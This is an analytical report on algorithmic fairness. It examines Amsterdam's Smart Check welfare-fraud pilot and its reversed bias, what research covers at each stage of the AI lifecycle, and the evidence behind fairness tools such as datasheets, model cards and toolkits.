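Accounts differ on how accurate the model was in the pilot. Lighthouse Reports found that Smart Check mostly led to more investigations than the old process and was barely any better at choosing cases. Openresearch.amsterdam says that the final evaluation found the model seemed to perform better, with fewer false positives. They cannot both be right if they make the same comparison, because a model that flags more applications and is wrong about as often produces more false positives. For example, if caseworkers flagged 112 of 1,600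 applications, or 7 per cent, and half of those flags were wrong, there would be 56 false positives. A model that flagged 160 applications and was wrong just as often would produce 80.

The journalists' version is better documented, since they explain their method and published the totals behind it. But neither version compares the model and the caseworkers under the same conditions. According to Lighthouse, Smart Check fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no caseworker decisions on the same applications to compare with the model's. The Pulitzer Center article says a person also reviewed each application. The register describes staff checking what the model had already flagged, which does not show whom they would have picked without it.

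Lighthouse thinks the threshold was too low, and the mix of cases in the training data may explain why. When half the cases are investigation-worthy, as in that data, a score of 0.56 means odds of about 1.27 to 1. If only 7 per cent of real applicants are investigation-worthy and nothing else differs, the same score means odds of about 0.1 to 1, or a probability of 9 per cent. The real mismatch was probably smaller, since the model's flags were right about as often as the caseworkers'. A higher threshold would still have cut the number of investigations, but it is less clear that it would have removed the bias.

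### Why the bias changed direction

The simplest explanation, that reweighting overcorrected, could explain the result on nationality but not the result on sex. The city had not corrected for sex, and in testing the reweighted model still wrongly flagged men more often, as the first version had. In the pilot, it wrongly flagged women more often. Something other than the reweighting must have changed between the test and the pilot, unless the reversal was due to chance.

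With only 1,600 applications, it is hard to rule out chance as the cause of the 22 per cent gap. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of men and 12.2 per cent of women. A gap at least this large would occur about one time in six even if the model treated the sexes alike. If the rates were 20 and 24.4 per cent, it would occur about one time in thirty. The gap is therefore weaker evidence of bias than it sounds, consistent with the city's view that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Small numbers may also have affected the earlier tests, including the one that seemed to show that reweighting had worked.

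The city used the false positive share both times, so the choice of measure cannot explain the reversal. But that choice did make the earlier success fragile, because reweighting does not force false positive shares to be equal. They happened to be almost equal on the test applications, and could differ more with a different set of applicants.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the model wrongly flags people for having either several addresses or savings, and that nobody has both. The first version wrongly flags 30 per cent of people with several addresses and 10 per cent of people with savings. Reweighting changes both figures to 20 per cent. Each row of the table describes 100 non-Western and 100 Western applicants, all of them honest.

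| | Non-Western: several addresses / savings | Western: several addresses / savings | Wrong flags, non-Western | Wrong flags, Western |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, test applicants | 40 / 20 | 20 / 40 | 14 | 10 |
| Reweighted, test applicants | 40 / 20 | 20 / 40 | 12 | 12 |
| Reweighted, new applicants | 30 / 20 | 20 / 50 | 10 | 14 |

The model is the same in the last two rows. In the last row, fewer non-Western applicants have several addresses, more Western applicants have savings, and the bias is reversed.

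Some evidence suggests that the people in the test did differ from those in the pilot. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the proportion of people who had nothing to investigate. For the first version, this was 53 per cent of Dutch nationals and 40 per cent of others, so around half of the people tested were worth investigating. If these figures come from the test on the previous year's applications, as the matching gap of 30 per cent suggests, that test probably did not contain a normal cross-section of applicants, whereas the pilot took every application that arrived.

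Inspectors may also have judged flags differently in the pilot than in the test. They decide whether a flag was justified, and the city admitted that this was subjective. If they cleared women and Dutch nationals more readily in the pilot, the recorded number of wrong flags for those groups would have risen even if the model had behaved as before.

The best explanation for the pattern is therefore a difference between the test and the pilot, in either the applicants or the inspectors' judgements, though chance is also a serious possibility. The published totals are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The city could learn more from the individual records by comparing the features of the two sets of applicants and by having a second inspector judge a sample from each without knowing which set an applicant came from. It could also run the first version of the model on the pilot's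 applications. If that version also wrongly flagged more Dutch nationals and women, reweighting did not cause the pattern. Even this might be difficult, because the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data when it repeated parts of its analysis for the journalists.

### Three readings of the outcome

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project, and the city council agreed the following April. The decision can be read as a success, because the city had decided beforehand what would count as failure, looked for it and stopped after one summer, while Rotterdam had used its model for years. But the city found the problem only through the pilot, after the impact assessments, outside reviews and reweighting had cleared the model for use. The pilot also exposed real applicants to mistaken investigations.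 The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

De Zwart and the Participation Council think the goal was wrong from the start. De Zwart says the city followed all the usual advice on responsible AI in pursuit of "fundamentally a bad idea", and asks why it did not build a model to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, suggests that governments might do better to prevent fraud in the first place. The pilot's results don't show whether the goal was wrong. If only 3 per cent of applications are fraudulent, the council's objection would apply even to a perfectly fair model.

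Members of the team believed a better model was possible. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that stopping the pilot sent every application back to caseworkers, who have biases of their own. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the old process discriminates. Berkers has a good point, but the pilot gives little reason to expect that another year would have been enough. The team could easily have raised the threshold, but it did not know why the bias had changed direction, so it had nothing definite to correct. A fairer trial would have assigned applications at random to caseworkers or the model, and had the same inspectors judge all the flags without knowing which of the two had raised them.

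Harry Bodaar, the city's welfare policy adviser, said in March 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to assess applicants again. The register lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as fairer and more accurate than staff. The Participation Council ceased to exist in 2024. In June 2026 the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences presented a handbook on involving residents in the city's technology projects, including a method that gives them a part in decisions throughout development. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

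## Which stages research has studied most and least

Published research has focused more on finding and reducing bias than on explaining it. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) covers 95 studies, of which 75 looked for bias, 56 tried to reduce it, and only 21 tried to explain where it came from. The method the studies mentioned most often was reweighting. Amsterdam's team used this standard method to reduce its model's bias, but had no good way to find out why the bias changed direction in the pilot.

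### Four counts of different research

Nepomuceno and Petrillo also sorted the studies by stage, as did three other reviews. Black and colleagues covered fairness in machine learning, Nirujan and colleagues covered responsible AI in working systems, and *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared what companies and universities publish on the safety and reliability of generative AI.

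| Review | Where the papers came from | Papers kept | What a paper had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues | Eight conferences, mostly 2018 to 2022, and Google Scholar | About 300 of 1,000 | Identify, measure or reduce unfairness caused by a choice at a particular stage, or describe a case of it |
| Nepomuceno and Petrillo | The Scopus database, searched for "software" and "fairness" up to September 2025 | 95, from 1,722 search results | Have fairness as its main subject and run to at least eight pages |
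| Nirujan and colleagues | Six databases, citations and recent conference programmes | 44, mostly from 2,590 database records | Offer a practical method, process or tool for systems in production |
| Strauss and colleagues | Five AI companies and six American universities, January 2020 to March 2025 | 1,178 of 9,439 | Concern safety or reliability, as judged by keywords and a language model |

These choices affect the results. Three of Black and colleagues' eight conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) mainly publish new machine learning methods, so their survey was likely to find a lot of work on training. The smallest corpus, Nirujan and colleagues' 44 papers, also depends heavily on who selected it. When their two reviewers first judged the full papers, their agreement was only 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They settled their differences by discussion, but another pair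 might have chosen different papers.

### Training and the earliest stages

Black and colleagues found that fairness research concentrates on training, and mainly on ways to reduce a model's disparities. They count setting separate thresholds for each group as part of this stage, although a bank would set them at deployment. They found very little on the decision to build a system, including few accounts of how an organisation decided for or against one, even though they also searched for each stage by name.

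One review of about 300 papers found that only 52 (17 per cent) offered a way to measure in advance whether a design choice would cause unfairness. Another 15 papers on measurement just proposed new fairness measures. A bank with gaps in its loan records, for example, could learn from one kind of paper that dropping incomplete rows can harm a group, and could use another kind to correct the finished model. With a way to measure unfairness in advance, it could estimate the harm before choosing how to handle the gaps.

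How well research covers a stage therefore depends on the question. Researchers have proposed many ways to correct unfairness during training, but few have examined which modelling choices create it. On data collection, Black and colleagues found many examples of unrepresentative or badly labelled data and many ways to compensate for it afterwards, but much less work on preventing these problems during collection. On data preparation, they found more work on choosing features than on filling in missing values or turning text into numbers. Meister and colleagues have since added to work on the last of these by experimenting with tokenizers.

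Nepomuceno and Petrillo also found little research on the early stages, with six studies on problem definition compared with 31 on model development. They also sorted the same 95 studies by the steps of an ordinary software project and put seven under planning. Only three studies appear under both planning and problem definition, so the two labels captured mostly different work. Together they cover only ten of the 95 studies, so the shortage does not depend on which label is used.

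Nirujan and colleagues seem to contradict this. Half of their 44 studies dealt with requirements, the closest match in their scheme to the decision to build and problem formulation. The table gives their counts by stage and by each study's main approach, and a study can count at several stages.

| Stage | Monitoring in use | Audit and compliance | Controls across the lifecycle | Tracing data and models | Safeguards before training | Total |
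|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 2 | 14 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 22 |
| Data collection | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Data cleaning | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Data labelling | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature engineering | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Training | 5 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 23 |
| Evaluation | 3 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 22 |
| Deployment | 11 | 13 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 34 |
| Monitoring | 13 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 30 |

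Of the 22 studies on requirements, 14 are about audit and compliance, which means turning laws, standards and safety rules into checks that a team or a program can carry out. Such a check might require a team to record the purpose of its hiring model, but not to consider whether the model should predict past hiring decisions. The 22 studies are therefore weak evidence that researchers have covered the choice of what a model should predict.

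The shortage of labelling studies is also specific to this corpus, which contains only one. Black and colleagues treat labelling as part of data collection and cite a body of research on the online workers who label data. Engineers who write about production systems may have neglected labels, even though other researchers have studied them.

### Why monitoring looks both popular and neglected

Nepomuceno and Petrillo classify 95 studies under two schemes. In their machine learning scheme, "monitoring and model retraining" is the largest group, with 34 studies. In their software scheme, only seven studies are on deployment and nine on maintenance.

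Of the 34 studies listed under monitoring, 30 are also listed under testing in the software scheme, and only 11 are listed under deployment or maintenance. The 34 include nine of the 13 studies whose main contribution is a method of testing or verification. A program that searches a trained model for discriminatory decisions could therefore count as monitoring even if nobody had used the model on real applicants.

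Twenty-two of the 34 appear under testing but not under deployment or maintenance. Counting these 22 as evaluation adds 19 to that group, which already included the other three, and reverses the ranking.

| Stage in the machine learning scheme | Studies, as published | Studies, with the 22 moved |
|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | 6 | 6 |
| Data collection and preparation | 25 | 25 |
| Model development | 31 | 31 |
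| Model evaluation | 28 | 47 |
| Monitoring and retraining | 34 | 12 |

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that people also use "monitoring" for tracking a model's performance during training and for watching its behaviour in tests before release. "Post-processing" is ambiguous too. Nepomuceno and Petrillo put 45 studies in this category, but they include anything done after training. Most fairness researchers use the term to mean a change to a model's outputs.

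Nirujan and colleagues' totals for deployment and monitoring are high because their database search returned only papers containing a term such as "monitoring", "drift detection", "audit" or "logging". The totals are therefore not evidence that researchers in general favour these last two stages. Many of the 44 studies presented a design, a prototype or a controlled experiment, and few reported long-term use in a real production system.

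### Published research on systems in use

Strauss and colleagues found that companies' safety research increasingly concentrates on testing and alignment, which means making a model behave as people intend. They regard both areas as mainly pre-deployment. To compare institutions, they split credit for each paper among its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

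They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and effects, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. These topics made up 4 per cent of the companies' generative AI papers (67 of 1,527) and 6 per cent of the universities' (217 of 3,578). The difference varied by topic. Companies published eight papers on misinformation, compared with 53 from universities. They published 24 on errors such as false statements and faulty code, compared with 28 from universities, which was twice the universities' share of all papers, perhaps because customers notice such errors.

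The line between research before and after deployment is less clear than these figures suggest. A language model assigned each safety paper to a single category based on its title and abstract. The alignment category was pre-deployment by definition, but it included some papers on sycophancy, a fault that matters mostly once a model is in use. Strauss and colleagues had two language models recheck the papers on testing, and the models judged that 15 to 35 per cent dealt substantially with systems in use, with little difference between companies and universities. Companies also do research they don't publish. OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their deployed models closely, but outsiders usually learn the results only when something has gone wrong.

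The four reviews are easier to reconcile if we distinguish designing a monitor from observing a system in use. Engineers have proposed many monitors, but published observations of real systems are scarcer, in research on both fairness and generative AI. Of the 95 studies Nepomuceno and Petrillo reviewed, 82 had only academic authors and the other 13 had authors from both universities and companies.

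This scarcity appears across very different sets of papers, as does the large amount of work on training. Both fairness surveys found a shortage of work on choosing a target, and little in the third review casts doubt on that. Both surveys also found more work on correcting unfairness than on tracing its cause, although they define such work differently. The rankings of monitoring and labelling depend on the search terms and categories, so they are a poor basis for funding decisions.

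### Robustness and accountability

None of the four reviews shows how research on robustness is distributed across the stages. Nirujan and colleagues found safety and robustness in many of the studies they reviewed but did not break this down by stage. Strauss and colleagues put work on robustness to small changes in the same category as benchmarks and audits. Black and colleagues list methods for coping with distribution shift, but they selected papers for their relevance to fairness, so their survey would miss a method that only kept a model accurate.

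There is slightly more evidence on accountability. It was the most common concern in Nirujan and colleagues' review, along with auditability, so their table is the nearest thing to a count of accountability research by stage. However, they had searched for audits and record-keeping, and many of the studies were about logs, dataset histories and evidence of compliance. Fewer gave a concrete way to assign responsibility or include human decisions in the process. Logs can help a court or regulator question a company, but they do not determine who is accountable or what penalty would apply.

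Strauss and colleagues found only about 22 papers on disclosure, auditing and standards among more than 5,000 on generative AI. This figure comes from a keyword search and combines all lifecycle stages, so it suggests that there is little research on these topics but does not show which stages lack it.

### Whether neglected stages cause more harm

Whether a stage with few papers needs more research depends on how much harm begins there and whether further research could prevent it. The obvious place to look for how much harm begins at each stage is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm or near-harm involving AI. By March 2026 it held 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

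In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) classified the 874 incidents in the database as of January 2025. Each incident could belong to several categories. They also asked 86 people who build software with existing AI models to rate how important it was to address each kind of failure, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

| Kind of failure | Developers' average rating | Share of incidents |
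|---|---|---|
| Poor reliability or robustness | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 4.21 | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Problems in fine-tuning data | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Poor data management | 4.35 | 3.1% |
| Leaks of private data | 4.55 | 2.1% |
| Problems in the original training data | 4.52 | 0.5% |

Developers gave their three highest ratings to problems that account for few recorded incidents. They may be worrying about the wrong things, but the incident database also under-reports faults in data because, as Gao and colleagues point out, it reflects what users see. When face recognition software identifies the wrong person, a journalist can report the false match but probably can't inspect the training photographs, so the incident counts as poor reliability even if those photographs caused it.

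The same problem affects any attempt to sort incidents by stage. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, contrast AI with aviation, where operators must report incidents and the reports include an analysis. Outsiders seldom know exactly why an AI system failed, so Pittaras and McGregor had experts infer the likely technical causes from public reports. Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied this scheme, or any other, to the whole database.

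*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes a form for recording AI security incidents that includes a field for the lifecycle stage, but this is the stage the model had reached when the incident happened. The hospital software's bias would be recorded as a problem in operation, although it entered when the developer chose to predict spending. Most harm to the public happens once a system is in use, so a count based on this field would point to the last stages almost regardless of the causes.

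Companies can record causes when they investigate their own services, as Microsoft did with its production incidents. But those investigations mainly concern software and infrastructure faults, and would not normally reveal a badly chosen prediction target.

The number of incidents also does not measure the amount of harm. A single entry may describe one person's injury or a tool that scored millions of people, and Sidhu and colleagues list counting such cases as an unsolved problem. Public databases depend heavily on news reports, so they will miss most rejections by hiring software.

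The incident data therefore cannot show that problem formulation, or any other early stage, deserves more research. They better support studying how people use systems after release, because almost a third of incidents involve irresponsible or unintended use, and this category partly indicates why the failure happened. Half of all incidents involve poor reliability or robustness, so the missing count for robustness is an important gap.

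A stage that causes a lot of harm may not need many new methods. Changing the label removed most of the measured disparity in the hospital software, and more organisations could check their own targets now. The case for more research is stronger where a team knows something is wrong but can't trace the cause, as in Amsterdam. Better ways of tracing causes would also make incident records more useful for deciding which stages to study next.

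### Why some stages get less attention

Black and colleagues suggest that researchers avoid the early stages and deployment because these offer few chances for new mathematics or impressive measurements. Reviewers may see a case study as an old method applied to a new problem. This explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits researchers' choice of datasets. Of the 95 studies that Nepomuceno and Petrillo examined, 48 used a set of American census records called Adult, 37 used the German credit records and 30 used the COMPAS data. Researchers can test a new training method on these datasets straight away, but other people have already chosen the sample and usually the target, which leaves little to study about those choices.

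A division between disciplines adds to the problem. Researchers in human-computer interaction often identify problems by interviewing the people who build or use a system, while machine learning researchers design the corrections. Interviews may miss technical causes, such as a program that fails to match a woman's records after she changes her name, and they seldom describe a system in enough detail for others to reproduce the fault. Machine learning researchers rarely test their corrections on the systems where the interviewers found the problems.

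Researchers who specialise in one stage can also miss how problems at different stages interact. Black and colleagues cite a study of active sampling, in which a team chooses additional examples to make up for an unrepresentative sample. The study found that active sampling could make the model less fair when the labels were also biased. A researcher who studied only the sample would have recommended the method. Counting papers by stage does not capture such interactions.

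Strauss and colleagues attribute the shortage of research on systems in use to a lack of access, because companies hold the records of what users ask and how models respond, and outsiders see only fragments. But access cannot be the whole explanation, since companies have it and still publish proportionally less than universities on high-risk uses. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to publish evidence that could hurt sales or help someone sue them. They also think that concern about existential risk has drawn attention towards models and away from the products built on them, though their counts are not a test of this.

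Under one proposal, companies running high-risk systems would share privacy-protected records through a secure connection. Approved academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more, and regulators could demand the rest. Companies that took part would have some legal protection. This could produce many more studies of deployment and monitoring, but it would add little to research on the decision whether to build a system, because a system that an organisation decides against produces no records.

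## Tools for each stage and the evidence that they work

Hundreds of tools can help teams avoid the faults described so far. Some are lists of questions or standard forms, and others are programs that measure disparities or keep records automatically. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) collected 226 of them and found that most of their makers had not reported any evidence that the tools work. The table gives the main tools for each stage and the evidence for them.

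| Stage | Main tools | What they detect or record | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to build | Viability questions, community juries | Whether a model would improve on current practice, and what the people affected think | Black and colleagues found no test of the questions in practice |
| Problem formulation | Validity questions, comparison of the target with other measures | A proxy that fits some groups worse than others | The comparison exposed the bias in the hospital software; the questions are largely untested |
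| Data collection | Datasheets | Who is in a dataset, how they got there and whether they consented | In one experiment, engineers noticed ethical issues earlier and more often |
| Data preparation | Data quality checks | Gaps, outliers and imbalance between groups | They find faults in data, but Black and colleagues found none that shows how a team's own choices affect fairness |
| Training | Mitigation algorithms in toolkits | Nothing; they reduce a chosen disparity | They often work on test data, but can make matters worse if labels are wrong |
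| Evaluation | Fairness measures in toolkits, model cards | Gaps between groups; a model's intended use and limits | The measures show a gap but not its cause; the makers of model cards tried them on two hypothetical cases |
| Deployment | Lineage records, automatic release checks | Which data, code and model are in use; missing test results or approvals | Mostly prototypes |
| Monitoring | Drift alarms, fairness monitors | Changes in inputs, outcomes and disparities | They detect changes, but teams may ignore them after too many useless alarms |

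### Datasheets and a test of their effect

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that dataset makers supply a datasheet, like those that list the test results and recommended uses of electronic components. It gives makers questions to answer in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preparation, uses, distribution and maintenance. It recommends that they read all the questions before collecting data, while they can still change their plans, and answer them as the work goes on.

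Most of the datasheet's questions need more than a yes or no. If the dataset is a sample, its makers explain how they checked that it represents the larger population. They also give each subgroup's share of the data, explain why any information is missing, and describe how people consented or could withdraw consent. A bank that bought loan records could learn from the datasheet that the seller had dropped incomplete rows, although the seller might not have counted how many of those rows came from each group.

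Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. A dataset's creators can record only what they know, and LAION-5B's creators would have known too little to describe its contents fully.

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether datasheets change what engineers notice. Machine learning engineers thought aloud as they worked with unfamiliar training data for face recognition, some with a datasheet for the data and some without. Those with a datasheet noticed ethical issues earlier and more often, and they relied on it heavily to understand those issues.

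Few tools have evidence this direct. But an engineer who notices a problem may not be free to fix it when there is a deadline. Boyd's participants also had a completed datasheet to read, while many datasets have none. Black and colleagues found no study of whether datasheets prevent mistakes when a team builds a real model.

### Model cards and Pipeline Cards

A model card is a short document that describes a finished model's intended use, performance, limits and risks for readers who may include customers and the public. According to Kuehnert and colleagues, later research found that the cards' emphasis on accuracy can lead people to overlook other harms, including some that matter more to affected communities.

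A model card can be accurate and still mislead. For example, a card for the first version of Epic's sepsis model could have included the AUROC that Epic measured but left out that the model relied partly on what doctors had already ordered.

Black and colleagues proposed Pipeline Cards, which cover the choices that led to a model. The first questions are about what the organisation could do instead of building a model, and whether it has the staff and money to maintain one. Some of the later questions are about very specific problems. For example, a program that drops records with special characters may remove people with accents in their names, and software that links records by surname may work less well for people with multi-part surnames. The last questions include what would make the team shut the system down and how people can challenge its decisions.

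One question is whether the proxy is equally closely related to the goal for everyone the model will cover. A team that answered it by comparing spending with illness in each racial group would have found the fault in the hospital software, but a team could also write "yes" without checking. The students who struggled to trace harms to a stage had just heard a lecture on the lifecycle, so a list of stages and questions may not be enough. Black and colleagues were still testing the cards with practitioners and students when they published them.

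### AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn

Fairness toolkits are free software libraries that a programmer can add to an existing project. Two of the best known are AI Fairness 360, which IBM developed, and Fairlearn, which a community of volunteers and researchers maintains. The programmer supplies the data and the model's predictions, specifies which column holds the sensitive attribute, such as sex, and chooses a measure. The toolkit then calculates the gap between groups. Both toolkits also offer algorithms for reducing such gaps. AI Fairness 360 includes reweighing, the kind of method Amsterdam used.

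AI Fairness 360 has about 70 measures, and whether a model appears fair can depend on which ones a team uses. For the loan model that flagged borrowers in two groups with different base rates, a toolkit would show gaps in selection rates and false positive rates, but none in false negative rates or precision. A team that checked only false negative rates and precision could report that its model was fair.

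A team can't avoid choosing among fairness measures by calculating all of them. If it tested 70 measures at the usual 5 per cent significance level on a model that treated two groups exactly alike, it should expect three or four false alarms. The team, not the software, has to decide in advance which errors matter.

Black and colleagues also point out that toolkits do not show which stage caused a gap. The software treats the labels as correct, so it cannot detect that a bank has counted late payers as defaulters. A team that goes straight from the measured gap to a mitigation algorithm may never look for the cause.

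### Records that link data, code and model

Months after a release, a team may need to prove which data and code produced the model in use. Ordinary logs are weak evidence because someone can edit them. Nirujan and colleagues describe lineage records that make edits detectable with a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but even a tiny change to the file gives a different one.

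In one design, the record works as follows:

1. The team saves its training data, preparation code, settings and trained model.
2. A program calculates a hash for each of these files.
3. The program combines the hashes and hashes the result, until a single value, the root, represents everything.
4. The team stores the root in a shared ledger that it cannot quietly alter.
5. An auditor later repeats the calculation on the files and compares the new root with the stored one.

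If someone has since changed one borrower's income from $30,000 to $31,000, the data file's hash and the root will both be different. The auditor can also check that the model in use is the one that passed the tests. Some systems do this automatically and block a release if the hashes don't match or a required test result is missing.

A matching root shows that nobody has changed the files, but not whether the data were suitable in the first place. A perfect lineage record for the hospital software would have securely linked the model to a year of patients' spending, without showing whether spending was the right data to use. A hash also cannot restore a lost file. Amsterdam could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and a hash would only have confirmed that a new split was different. The city needed to keep the file itself. Version control systems can do this,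 and one design uses them to store each version of the data with a record of who labelled it.

Automatic records stay up to date, whereas Nirujan and colleagues found that documents written by hand after development soon stop matching the code and data. But Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets, because answering the questions by hand makes people think about what they are doing and gives them a chance to change it. It would make sense for software to record facts such as file versions and row counts, and for people to answer the questions about purpose, consent and likely harm.

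### How many tools have been validated

Kuehnert and colleagues found their 226 tools by searching for papers on responsible AI and going through five earlier reviews. They kept tools that gave concrete guidance to a recognisable kind of user. They left out statements of principle, tools for governments, and tools too narrow for general use, such as those for a single type of model at one stage.

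The review counted 82 of the tools (36.3 per cent) as validated. The next table shows how many of the 82 address each stage. A tool can count at several stages. The review split evaluation into testing, which checks that the system runs correctly, and validation, which checks that it is good enough to deploy.

| Stage | Validated tools | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to build | 14 | 17.1% |
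| Problem formulation | 27 | 32.9% |
| Data collection | 41 | 50.0% |
| Data preparation | 44 | 53.7% |
| Training | 49 | 59.8% |
| Evaluation: testing | 39 | 47.6% |
| Evaluation: validation | 42 | 51.2% |
| Deployment | 19 | 23.2% |
| Monitoring | 22 | 26.8% |

The review set a low bar for validation, accepting any tool whose makers reported an experiment, a pilot, real-world use or even a hypothetical case study. A hypothetical case can show readers how to fill in a form, and running a toolkit's code shows that the code works, but neither shows whether using the tool leads to a better system. The review cites datasheets as a tool with a real-world pilot, yet Black and colleagues found no evidence on whether they prevent mistakes in real projects. Both can be right, since a pilot may show only that people can complete the form.

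Far fewer than 82 tools, therefore, have a proven effect. The review may have missed some evidence, because it relied on each tool's own documentation and did not count later tests by other people.

Only two of the validated tools cover every stage. The US Government Accountability Office's Accountability Framework gives auditors key questions and procedures, and Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist gives questions to organisations that build AI. A tool counts as covering a stage if it contains anything about it, so neither has been shown to work at every stage.

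The tools also serve some groups much more than others. Of the 82 tools, 78.0 per cent are for developers, 18.3 per cent for an organisation's leaders, 11.0 per cent for people who use a model's output at work, and 9.8 per cent (eight tools) for the communities affected. Only one of those eight, Microsoft's Community Jury, deals with the decision to build a system. Many of the others help only once a system is running, when the harm may already have happened. One example is a browser extension that shows people who may be targeting them with political adverts.

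### Which tools teams maintain and use

A fairness tool may stop working if no one maintains it. Mim, Zohra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 62 open-source fairness tools. Only about 20 of them (32 per cent) had any code changes in the previous year. Some of the rest may be finished, but software usually needs updates to keep working with newer versions of the programs it depends on.

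Of the 62 tools, 30 only measure bias and 32 can also reduce it. Most were designed for models that sort cases into categories, and only ten support language models or other software that processes text. A company that builds a chatbot therefore has far fewer tools to choose from than a bank that scores loan applications.

Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, examined 1,885 GitHub repositories (collections of project code) that seemed to mention one of 13 fairness libraries, and found that 204 actually used one. In 66 per cent of these, developers used the library on the data after labelling, in 63 per cent before or during training, and in 43 per cent after evaluating the model. Many projects used it at more than one point.

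These figures suggest that developers apply fairness tools at several stages, but about 71 per cent of the projects were tutorials or other learning exercises. Only 60 repositories addressed a real-world problem, such as credit approval or keeping patients in care. The true share of real uses may be somewhat higher, because Das and colleagues left out real-world projects with only one contributor, and companies' private code does not appear on GitHub. However, one project they cite as an example of data fairness work used only a data conversion function that has no effect on fairness.

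They also collected 4,212 posts from the libraries' discussion pages. Users reported bugs and installation problems, asked which method to choose, and struggled to work out what fairness meant for their own projects.

Even teams that use these libraries may not keep the results. Nirujan and colleagues cite an analysis of 85 open-source projects that used libraries for fairness, privacy or model explanation. The developers usually logged training results and system performance, but rarely fairness measures or results for subgroups. If someone later complained about one of these systems, there might be no record of what the team found.

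In another analysis they cite, of 53,925 repositories, experiment trackers were much more common than tools that check a model after deployment or monitor it for drift. Experiment trackers help developers immediately and are easy to add, while the other tools often require changes to the whole system.

*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports interviews with 26 practitioners whose projects spanned 23 countries. Some at first confused fairness with accuracy. Their teams took steps such as balancing and cleaning data, but inconsistently and with gaps in the documentation. Fairness often came second to model performance, deadlines and unfinished features. The sample is too small to show how common each problem is, but the interviews suggest that another toolkit would not help much where nobody has set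 aside time to use it.

### False assurance and later scrutiny

Kuehnert and colleagues worry that unvalidated tools can give a false sense of assurance. They think an organisation that has completed a checklist may stop looking for problems and is unlikely to seek independent evidence that the checklist works. They cite research in which developers relied too heavily on tools for explaining models. Amsterdam's experience fits this concern, since its model had passed several reviews before the live pilot revealed bias.

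The main reply is that even an imperfect record lets someone else check the work later. The Amsterdam case supports this too. The city had kept its code and documents and was willing to share them, so journalists could find a bias against parents that officials had missed.

Documentation can also expose problems across a whole field. *TEDI* (2025) sets out 143 questions that a reader can answer from a dataset's documentation, each worded to give a consistent and verifiable response. *TEDI* applied them to more than 100 datasets that combine different kinds of data, such as images and text, and found that many commonly used datasets did not meet minimum ethical standards. Some may have scored badly because their makers documented too little.

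Which argument is stronger depends on what the tool produces. A datasheet or lineage record contains facts, which are useful if they are true and outsiders can read them, even if nobody has shown that keeping the record improves the model. A toolkit score or completed checklist is often used as a reason to approve a system. If that result is misleading, people may be worse off than if the team had admitted it didn't know. Tools used for approval therefore need evidence first, and until they have it, a team should publish the measurements behind its verdict.

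Many toolmakers lack the money to gather that evidence, and Kuehnert and colleagues accept that focusing too narrowly on validation could hold back new ideas. They suggest treating a tool much like a model. Its makers would test whether it changes what teams do, check that it works on other kinds of system, and keep checking as development methods change. They would also ask the people affected what should count as the tool working.
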